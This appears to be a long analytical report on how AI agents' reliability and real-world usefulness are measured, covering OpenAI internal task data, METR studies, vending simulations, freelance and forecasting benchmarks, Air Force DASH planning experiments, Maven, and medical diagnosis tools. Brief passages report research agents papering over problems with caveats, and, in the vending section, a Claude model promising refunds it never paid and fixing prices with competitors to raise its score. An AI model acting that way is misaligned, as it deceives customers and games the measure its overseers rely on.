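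The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of fixing them. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model use left, although their instructions encouraged them to spend it.

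Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But abandoning a good idea on weak evidence is a bad decision by any standard, and a benchmark that specifies the method in advance can't test for this error because the agent has no opportunity to make it.

### How small errors add up

Longer jobs also give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose a job has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the job. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of success is pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step job succeeds about 37% of the time.

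| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | Job length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

The table can support either side of the argument about hype. An agent that scores 99% on short tasks would fail most 100-step jobs, even though its score looks nearly perfect. But raising that score to 99.5%, which looks like a trivial gain on a short test, doubles the length of job that the agent can do half the time.

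Both assumptions behind the formula matter. If the agent corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step becomes 0.1%, and the 100-step job succeeds 90% of the time. Errors may also cluster. Suppose the agent makes no errors in half of all jobs and gets 98% of steps right in the rest. Its average is still 99% per step, but it now completes 57% of 100-step jobs. So to predict an agent's performance on long jobs from its error rate on short ones, we also need to know how often it recovers and whether its failures are concentrated in certain kinds of job.

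### Measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues, who found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, divided reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. The agents they tested coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that timed out, but many had more trouble when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. The agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

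Predictability has two components, and only the first, calibration, has clearly improved. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 70% of the tasks for which it states 70% confidence. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of all tasks could state 70% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated, without helping its user decide which tasks to check. That requires the second component, which is being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Recent models got better at this on customer-service tasks but not on open-ended research tasks, where some of the newest got worse.

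The consistency score based on (2p − 1)², where p is a task's success rate, may make progress look slower than it is. If an agent improves from 10% to 50% on every task, its score falls from 0.64 to zero, because consistent failure scores as high as consistent success. Consistency could therefore seem to stall partly because agents have begun to succeed at tasks they once always failed. The score is still useful to a buyer, since an agent that works half the time is hard to plan around.

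Serious failures are harder to measure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* observes that most failures by agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the chance of breaking a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from one. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a grave violation (severity 1) in 1% of tasks, although a hospital would not regard them as equally safe. The researchers were aware of this problem and left safety out of their overall average.

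Newer models broke rules less often in the customer-service test. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. But the test had only 26 sound tasks, each run five times. Even if an agent committed no grave violations in 130 independent runs, its true rate of grave violations could be as high as about 2%. US aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and no benchmark of this size can provide evidence of reliability close to that.

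### What OpenAI's agents complete at work

In September and November 2026, OpenAI published figures from actual work rather than tests, showing how often agents succeeded at tasks its own researchers gave them. For the September report, an AI classifier read records of the work, estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

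The November report estimates how often agents finished without help. Besides the rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI reports one from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, both between March and October. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

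| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The effect could be large. If monitoring made up 20% of an agent's tasks and writing code for running models made up the other 80%, the agent would complete 36% of its tasks. If monitoring rose to 60%, the agent would complete 57% without getting better at either kind of task.

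The published figures could also understate the improvement if the tasks within each length group became harder. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks than before. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by testing old and new models on the same fixed sample of past requests.

A task counted as "completed" may still have been done incorrectly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A classifier that reads a session's record could also miss some of these mistakes.

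### Whether the 80% horizon at work is only minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these figures to estimate an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. His estimate of nine minutes at Google comes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. That chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

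The benchmark horizons he compares them with are about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. These horizons come from a rule of thumb, not from METR's measurements. The rule is that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch's index, so an error of five points would halve or double the gap. That uncertainty is substantial, but far too small to explain a 33-fold difference.

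A better explanation for much of the gap is whose working time each estimate is based on. METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the particular code, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the system, a task rated at five hours in METR's suite could be rated at half an hour at OpenAI. Naam replies, correctly, that his gaps are much larger than tenfold. But a tenfold correction would reduce them to 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold, or seven to eight months of progress at a four-month doubling time. A threefold correction would leave gaps of 11-fold and 14-fold, or a little over a year of progress.

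The choice of an 80% success rate also makes a large difference, because some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. On METR's simplest curve, with β equal to 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. If 15% of requests, whatever their length, are impossible because the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken, the agent must complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all requests. That requires odds of success of 16 to 1, so the 80% horizon drops from one hour to 15 minutes. The 50% horizon drops only from 4 hours to 2.8. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.

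Naam adjusted for such requests and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But small differences in the adjustment can change his 80% figure a lot, so the exact ratio of 33 is not very reliable.

His claim that the gap is widening depends on the success rate too. OpenAI's four published percentages allow a rough check. If we treat the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fit METR's curve to each month separately, we get:

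| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

A benchmark horizon that doubles every four months grows 3.4-fold over seven months. The 50% horizon at OpenAI grew almost as much, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents became much better at long tasks, but the curve of success against task length also became flatter, as it would if unclear requests and broken tools accounted for more of the remaining failures. Each month's curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks used here. Even so, the calculation somewhat supports Naam's view of dependable work and gives much less support to the idea that agents at OpenAI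 are barely improving.

Whether a task counts as a success depends on how people use the agent. A researcher who corrects it once and then gets four hours of work done will probably call the task a success, but OpenAI's November figures include only work that the agent finished alone. Naam's horizons are therefore too pessimistic for an assistant, but if nobody supervises the agent, they are closer to the truth than the benchmark figures. Nine-hour tasks at 80% success are well beyond what OpenAI's data support for unsupervised work.

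### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A high success rate doesn't guarantee that people save time, since they must also write instructions and check the result. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI saved time for 16 programmers working on software they already knew well. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use on each one.

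Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, the work took 19% longer with AI than without it.

The trial remains good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, but we can learn little from it about the tools of late 2026. The programmers used AI from early 2025, and they knew their code so well that AI had less to add. METR began a second trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) estimates that AI reduced working time in that trial by 18% for programmers who had also taken part in the first and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included the possibility of no effect.

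The second trial probably understated the benefit of AI. Many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI and told METR that they kept some tasks out of the trial so they wouldn't have to do them without it. If AI would have helped most with those tasks, the trial missed the largest time savings. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had in early 2025, but considered its data too weak to show by how much.

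Between February and April 2026, METR then surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers about how AI had changed their work. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because some of the extra work is worth less, such as an interactive dashboard that a project hardly needs.

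The reported gains may be too high. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

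Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, around the time METR's trial found that AI slowed programmers down. The two results could both be right, because the survey covered different people, who estimated value rather than speed. But programmers in the trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and both the survey and Anthropic's informal staff poll rely on similar self-reports.

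OpenAI's researchers value their agents highly too. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. In a larger survey, the median answer was that a team would give up 30% of its computing power to keep its agents for three months. That trade was hypothetical, though, and METR considered a similar question in its own survey weak evidence. Actual use is a little more convincing. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, although researchers who don't pay the bill have little reason to economise.

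### Agents that run a shop or take paid work

Running a small business requires a long series of connected decisions about stock, prices and suppliers, and the final bank balance can serve as a score. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of the company Andon Labs, built *Vending-Bench* to test how well AI agents make these decisions. In the simulation, an agent starts with $500, orders goods by email, sets prices for a vending machine and pays a small daily fee.

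Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But in its worst run, it sold nothing. The agent mistakenly treated an order as delivered, decided to close the business, and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the agent was a better shopkeeper than the person, and would not expect this kind of collapse.

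Later models handled a harder version, which lasts a simulated year, without collapsing in this way. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026, up from about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro three months earlier. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Opus 4.6 also promised customers refunds that it didn't pay, and it agreed on prices with competitors. Both increased its balance, so the higher score came partly from conduct that would get a real shop into trouble.

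Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real money in Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money. Staff talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools for tracking costs and customers mostly stopped losing money, though people could still talk them into bad deals. Part of the improvement came from the tools and stricter procedures, so it can't all be credited to better models.

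Paid freelance work is a harsher test. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including architectural drawings, video animation and data analysis. They had taken almost 29 hours on average. Evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%. Common faults included unfinished work, damaged files and poor quality.

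A model that could match professionals on many GDPval tasks was almost useless for whole freelance projects at about the same time. The projects were longer, and many required visual work that language models did badly, so we can't attribute the gap to missing context alone. Both results predate the much stronger models of mid-2026. When scores are this close to zero, a rise of one or two points could be a large improvement in ability, but the agent could still fail nearly every client.

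### Questions whose answers don't exist yet

Forecasting tournaments are unusually well protected against leaked answers, because a model can't have seen the answer in training, or find it in the test software, if the event hasn't happened. Forecasts are then checked against what happens. Most tournaments use a version of the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

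The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench regularly tests models on new questions about elections, prices, conflicts and other subjects. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, had an error score of 0.081 after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. A forecaster who was always 28 percentage points away from the truth would score 0.081, and one who was always 32 points away would score 0.101. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so they would close the gap in about 15 months if that pace held.

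In the Metaculus Cup, a public competition with several hundred mostly human entrants, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth in summer 2025 and fourth that autumn. Mantic built the system around language models and gave it tools to search for information, so its results reflect the whole system, not just the models. A single tournament has few enough questions for luck to affect the ranking, so two high places in a row are better evidence than one.

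These forecasting results are remarkably good compared with the freelance results. One likely reason is that a forecasting question already specifies the event, the date and who will decide whether the event happened. The forecaster only has to give a probability, rather than carry out fifty further steps without a mistake. An analyst who wants to know whether a port will close next month could reasonably consult such a system, but she would still have to realise that the port was the right thing to ask about and decide what to do if the answer was 30%.

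## Military planning: the US Air Force's DASH experiments

In the US Air Force, air battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. They also propose courses of action, which are plans for achieving what the commander wants that set out which forces act, in what order and with what support. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), Col. John Ohlund, who oversees the Air Force's experiments with AI planning tools, gives the example of a bomber that may be able to reach its target by several routes. Each route has its own risks and requires different help with refuelling, reconnaissance and suppressing air defences.

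The US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) produced two striking public claims about AI decision-making. One is that software wrote attack plans 400 times faster than human staff, and the other is that the best tool's plans were workable twice as often as people's. Neither figure measures how quickly a commander reached a decision or how good the decision was.

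### What people and software had to do

According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force breaks command and control into 52 separate choices. The first three experiments each covered a different part of the process. In DASH-1, in April 2025, the tools worked out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, such as attacking it, rescuing it or resupplying it. DASH-2, in July, was about choosing the best available weapon to destroy a target. DASH-3, in September, required complete courses of action for problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

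Each experiment lasted two weeks at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Four companies took part in DASH-1 and six in each of the other two, along with a team of Air Force programmers. The programmers built their tools during the event and revised them as battle managers tried them out.

In DASH-1, battle managers first worked through a combat scenario without the new software tools, then through a similar one with them (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Their average decision time fell sevenfold with the software, which made about as many errors as people did. The crews had more practice by the time they used the tools, but practice alone is unlikely to explain a speedup that large.

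### How eight seconds became "400 times faster"

The figure of 400 comes from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters that in DASH-2 human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced 10 in roughly eight seconds. That is about 320 seconds per course of action for the staff and 0.8 seconds for the AI tools, a ratio of 400.

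This number combines gains in speed and quantity. The software finished its set of plans in 8 seconds rather than 960, which is 120 times faster, and the set was 3.3 times as large. A commander who needs only two or three good options benefits from the speed, but the additional plans are useful only if they are workable and differ from the others.

Ohlund gave DefenseScoop very different figures for the same experiment, saying the machines made recommendations only 16 times faster but produced 30 times as many solutions. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) adds that the machines took less than ten seconds to make a recommendation. If that is 16 times faster, people needed less than three minutes, not 16 minutes. An airman who took part remembered the process taking about 10 minutes without the tools. The officials were probably timing different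 things, such as a single recommendation and a whole set of plans. Both "16 times" and "400 times" are hard to use until the Air Force defines them.

Some of the fast plans would not have worked. Claude gave few details, but said the mistakes were subtle, such as not choosing the right kind of sensor for the weather. A mistake like that is harder to notice than an absurd one, because the person checking the plan has to know the sensor's limits. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left programmers no time to build in all the relevant factors and checks.

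Ohlund was more favourable, saying the software's error rate was similar to that of people. Claude and Ohlund can both be right, because the people also made mistakes. But at equal error rates, software that produces more plans also produces more bad ones. If 70% of plans are valid, a set of three contains about one bad plan and a set of ten contains about three. One company's tool did score about 70%, and Ohlund said that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. The higher figure is an estimate, so it should count for less than a measured score.

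### What the 97% in DASH-3 can support

Henley reports that in DASH-3, AI tools generated courses of action in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. The Air Force considered 97% of the best tool's plans "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the human plans. Ohlund also said his team observed no hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant outputs that a model presents as correct.

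Henley doesn't state how many plans the Air Force scored, but the percentages imply a minimum. If they are simple shares rounded to the nearest whole number, the best tool produced at least 29 plans (28 of 29 is 97%) and the human crews at least 21 (10 of 21 is 48%). At those minimums, the standard errors would be about 3 and 11 points, and a gap of 49 points would still be very unlikely to come from chance or from picking the luckiest of several equally good tools. The estimate is less certain if many plans were for the same few problems, because a crew that misread the range of one missile could produce several bad plans from that mistake.

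Who judged the plans matters more. Henley doesn't identify the judges or mention whether they knew which plans came from software. Viability depends partly on professional opinion, and an officer who has spent two weeks helping a company improve its tool may rate its plans too generously. Judges could also rate software's plans more harshly than their colleagues' plans. The Air Force could rule out both kinds of bias by putting all the plans into the same format and giving them, unlabelled, to officers who had not taken part.

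The scores of the other tools would help too. If they were all above 90%, DASH-3 would be good evidence that current software can do this task. If most were near 50%, DASH-3 would show that one company had built a good tool, and the Air Force might gain speed but not quality by buying from another. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the AI plans "about 80% solutions", imperfect but useful as a starting point.

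### Whether the human planners had a fair chance

Ohlund himself raised several problems with the comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The Air Force deliberately chose unfamiliar problems involving several services and gave participants one hour to solve them. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for their normal networks and data.

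People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The people often forgot or misremembered details when they needed them, while the best tools retained everything. But the company behind the 97% had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. The "under a minute" figure excludes the time this took. If preparing the data took ten hours, for example, and the tool then saved 18 minutes per plan, it would have to write 34 plans before it saved any time overall. A long campaign might easily need that many, but someone would have to update the data and guidance as weapons, aircraft and orders changed.

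Part of the gap may therefore come from memory and bookkeeping rather than better tactical judgement. An ordinary program that looked up ranges and rejected impossible plans might have raised the human score considerably. Adding humans with such a program as a baseline would show how much of the improvement required AI.

But the Air Force has a good reason to make the problems unfamiliar. It expects battle managers in future wars to have to combine aircraft, ships, satellites and cyber operations, and several told DefenseScoop during DASH-2 that they found this difficult. One staff sergeant said he would automatically think of sending a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, when a satellite might do the job without risking a crew. If people like him will have to solve such problems, their current performance is a relevant baseline. DASH-3 is fairly good evidence that a well-prepared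 tool can help them, but much weaker evidence that software plans better than an experienced staff with specialists from each service.

The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures or delays themselves. We can't tell whether the best tool would have avoided the mistakes with sensors and weather that Claude described after DASH-2.

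No full report on DASH-3 appears to be public. The main figures come from an Air Force public affairs article and statements by Ohlund, whose office ran the experiment. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on the operators in DASH-2. It has no stake in any of the companies, but it is part of the same service, so its involvement is not an outside check.

### Whether the tools are improving from round to round

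Two more rounds followed in 2026. In May, the Air Force ran a larger experiment called MASH (the M stands for "Multi"), which joined the three earlier functions into one sequence. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces. The tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. In July, another DASH round included a crew led by a member of the Space Force. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes its task as recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action.

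| Round | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Identify possible and permitted actions | Decision time cut sevenfold | Errors on a par with people's |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 16 or 400 times faster | Errors on a par with people's; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Write courses of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
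| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six jobs in the time of one, by one officer's account | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and write courses of action | No figure | No figure |

The rise from 70% to 97% in two months is not good evidence of progress, because the first figure is for one company's tool choosing weapons and the second is for the best tool in a different task. The Air Force has kept the companies anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether the same ones took part. The speed figure rose from 7 to 400 over the spring and fell to 19 by the autumn, mainly because the task and the way officials measured speed changed. In DASH-1 they timed decisions by people and software together, while the later headline figures give the time the software needed to produce its output.

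MASH did show another kind of technical progress, because tools that three companies had built separately worked together, which none of the 2025 rounds had tested. But the published evidence on its results is limited. Two months afterwards, Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that data analysis was "ongoing" and that initial trends resembled the earlier successes. Henley also reports a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of the plans that crews submitted in the second week, but gives no numbers. By then, both the programmers and the crews had practiced for a week.

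The July round may make later comparisons easier. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that laboratory software assessed the crews' runs in real time, both with and without the companies' tools. If the Air Force keeps some of these scenarios secret, tests next year's tools on them, and scores the results the same way, it could measure a rate of progress. With a third round on the same problems, it could start to check whether progress is accelerating.

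Ohlund wants future experiments to use ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer and require trade-offs. Such problems are closer to the decisions commanders face, but they will be harder to score. Two officers could agree that a plan is feasible and still disagree about whether destroying a radar is worth risking two aircraft.

### Why faster plans may not mean faster decisions

After DASH-2, Claude said that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future and make the decision themselves. If checking takes much longer than writing, it determines most of the total time. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, whoever wrote it. With the times from DASH-2:

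| Plans | Writing | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human plans, all checked | 16 minutes | 6 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Ten software plans, all checked | 8 seconds | 20 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| Ten software plans, top three checked | 8 seconds | 6 minutes | About 6 minutes |

The 400-fold gain shrinks to about 1.1-fold if the officer checks every plan, and to 3.6-fold if she can rely on the software to put the best three first. So how well the software ranks plans may matter more than making it write them even faster. Two of the DASH-2 companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. Checking all 300 at two minutes each would take ten hours.

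Capt. Adam Sochia, a MASH participant, gave an estimate that comes closer to measuring the whole job. He said that one assignment had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could complete five or six in that time. This is one person's estimate, and some of the gain may come from a week's practice. Still, a fivefold or sixfold speedup in work that people and software do together would be more useful to a commander than a 400-fold speedup in one part of it. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model, and Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools in DASH-3 was ready for operational use.

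A high share of viable plans also matters less if people can reliably spot the bad ones. Suppose a crew writes three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable. The chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86%. Three software plans with a 97% chance each would almost always include a viable one, so the software's advantage is 14 points instead of 49. The advantage is still 49 points if nobody has time to check and the commander takes the first plan.

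Speed can be decisive when time is short. If a mobile missile launcher will leave in ten minutes, a plan that takes 19 minutes to write is useless, however good it is. A mediocre plan within a minute at least gives the commander something to consider. In a slower operation, an extra quarter of an hour may do no harm, and the commander would do better to spend it comparing options.

The tool can also influence the decision before anyone approves a plan. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) distinguishes systems that help commanders understand a situation from those that suggest what to do, and argues that the second kind reshapes the choices themselves. In the staff sergeant's case that would be an improvement, because the software could suggest a satellite he might not have considered. But an officer who looks only at the top three of 300 options leaves most of the choice to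 the ranking. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), a study of software for ground combat, finds that a computer could complete a full analysis quickly enough to be useful in some scenarios, but leaves open how commanders should work with such a system.

### Maven Smart System in operational use

The DASH tools are prototypes, but US forces already use another AI system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in combat. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and other data to identify possible targets. It can also recommend which aircraft and munitions to use against them, a task similar to the one in DASH-2. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Defense Department officials claim they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours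 of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign there.

That is good evidence that Maven can handle real data at a scale no DASH round has tested. But the number of targets bombed doesn't show how many Maven had identified correctly, how many civilians died, or how many targets the military would have hit without it. Officers could also have rejected many of its suggestions. Judging its decisions would require a sample of its recommendations, including the rejected ones, and an independent review of what was at each location.

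Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to a US admiral quoted in the Tom's Hardware article *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The same article reports that Maven helped US forces process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, or about 42 an hour. If both figures are right, the software's speed probably did not limit the campaign. Checking targets, getting approval and having enough aircraft and weapons are more likely limits, and faster software would not remove them.

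Tom's Hardware also reports that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps produced roughly as much targeting work as a 2,000-person cell did during the Iraq war. Even if the comparison is rough, that would be an enormous reduction in staff. However, the Iraq war cell predated Maven by years, and sensors, networks and ordinary software improved in the meantime. Part of Maven's benefit also comes from putting data in one place. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, which could save a lot of time even if its recommendations were no better than before.

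Maven is also spreading quickly. It had more than 20,000 active users by March 2026, four times as many as two years earlier, and some 5,500 Marines used it in one month that summer. This suggests commanders find it useful, but military users don't always have a choice. The Marine Corps, for example, replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, so a Marine who files a report counts as a user whether or not the system has improved any decision.

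Seck's *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, credits an AI tool with preventing aircraft losses in the Iran campaign. This is a claim about results rather than use, and saved aircraft are much closer to what a commander wants than the number of plans or users. To test it, the Air Force would have to estimate how many aircraft it would have lost without the tool, for example by comparing similar missions flown with and without it.

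## Medical diagnosis and driverless cars

Medicine and driving provide some of the best evidence on whether AI decisions lead to better results, because researchers can compare outcomes with and without AI. A chain of clinics can give an AI tool to half of its clinicians and compare how many patients in each group get better. A robotaxi company can compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. But deaths and serious injuries are rare in both settings, so researchers need a great many patients or miles to detect a difference in them.

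### Microsoft's test on published cases

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is the diagnostic system that far outscored physicians in Margondai and colleagues' example. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system or physician started with two or three sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before committing to one diagnosis. Many earlier tests instead gave a model the whole case at once.

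A language model with access to the full case file answered the requests. If the published case didn't include a test, the model made up a plausible result, so that a missing result wouldn't alert the diagnostician to being on the wrong track. Another model graded each diagnosis from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or 5 as correct, because the patient's treatment would be much the same as with the correct diagnosis. The researchers also estimated what the tests would cost.

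MAI-DxO is software that has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks for mistakes.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
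| o3 in MAI-DxO, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the advantage over the physicians came from o3 itself. The harness added one to seven points, and its clearest benefit with o3 was cutting testing costs by about 70% with no loss of accuracy.

The physicians worked under unusual conditions. All 21 were generalists (17 in primary care and four in hospitals), who would normally refer many such patients to specialists. Microsoft banned online searches and language models, partly because the physicians could have found the published cases. They spent about 12 minutes on each case, and the best of them got 41% right. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI results cover all 304, but this doesn't explain the gap, since the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. Most of the 56 also appeared after the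 models' training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gap either.

A more serious limitation is that every patient in the test had a disease notable enough to publish, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. A doctor who suspects rare diseases too readily would do well on these cases but badly in an ordinary clinic.

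Doctors also don't automatically diagnose better when they use a skilled model. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a review of trials, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through standard cases with or without a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

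Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for about three years and are not physicians. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green sign if it finds no problem and a yellow one for a moderate concern. For a serious concern, it shows a red alert that the clinician must read before continuing.

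WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whose clinical officer thought he had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest. She heard signs of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She believes that without the alert she would have sent him home.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Independent physicians read a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18, which implies that the diagnostic error rate fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%.

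These are large improvements, but the physicians judged only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record more, so their notes could improve more than their care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

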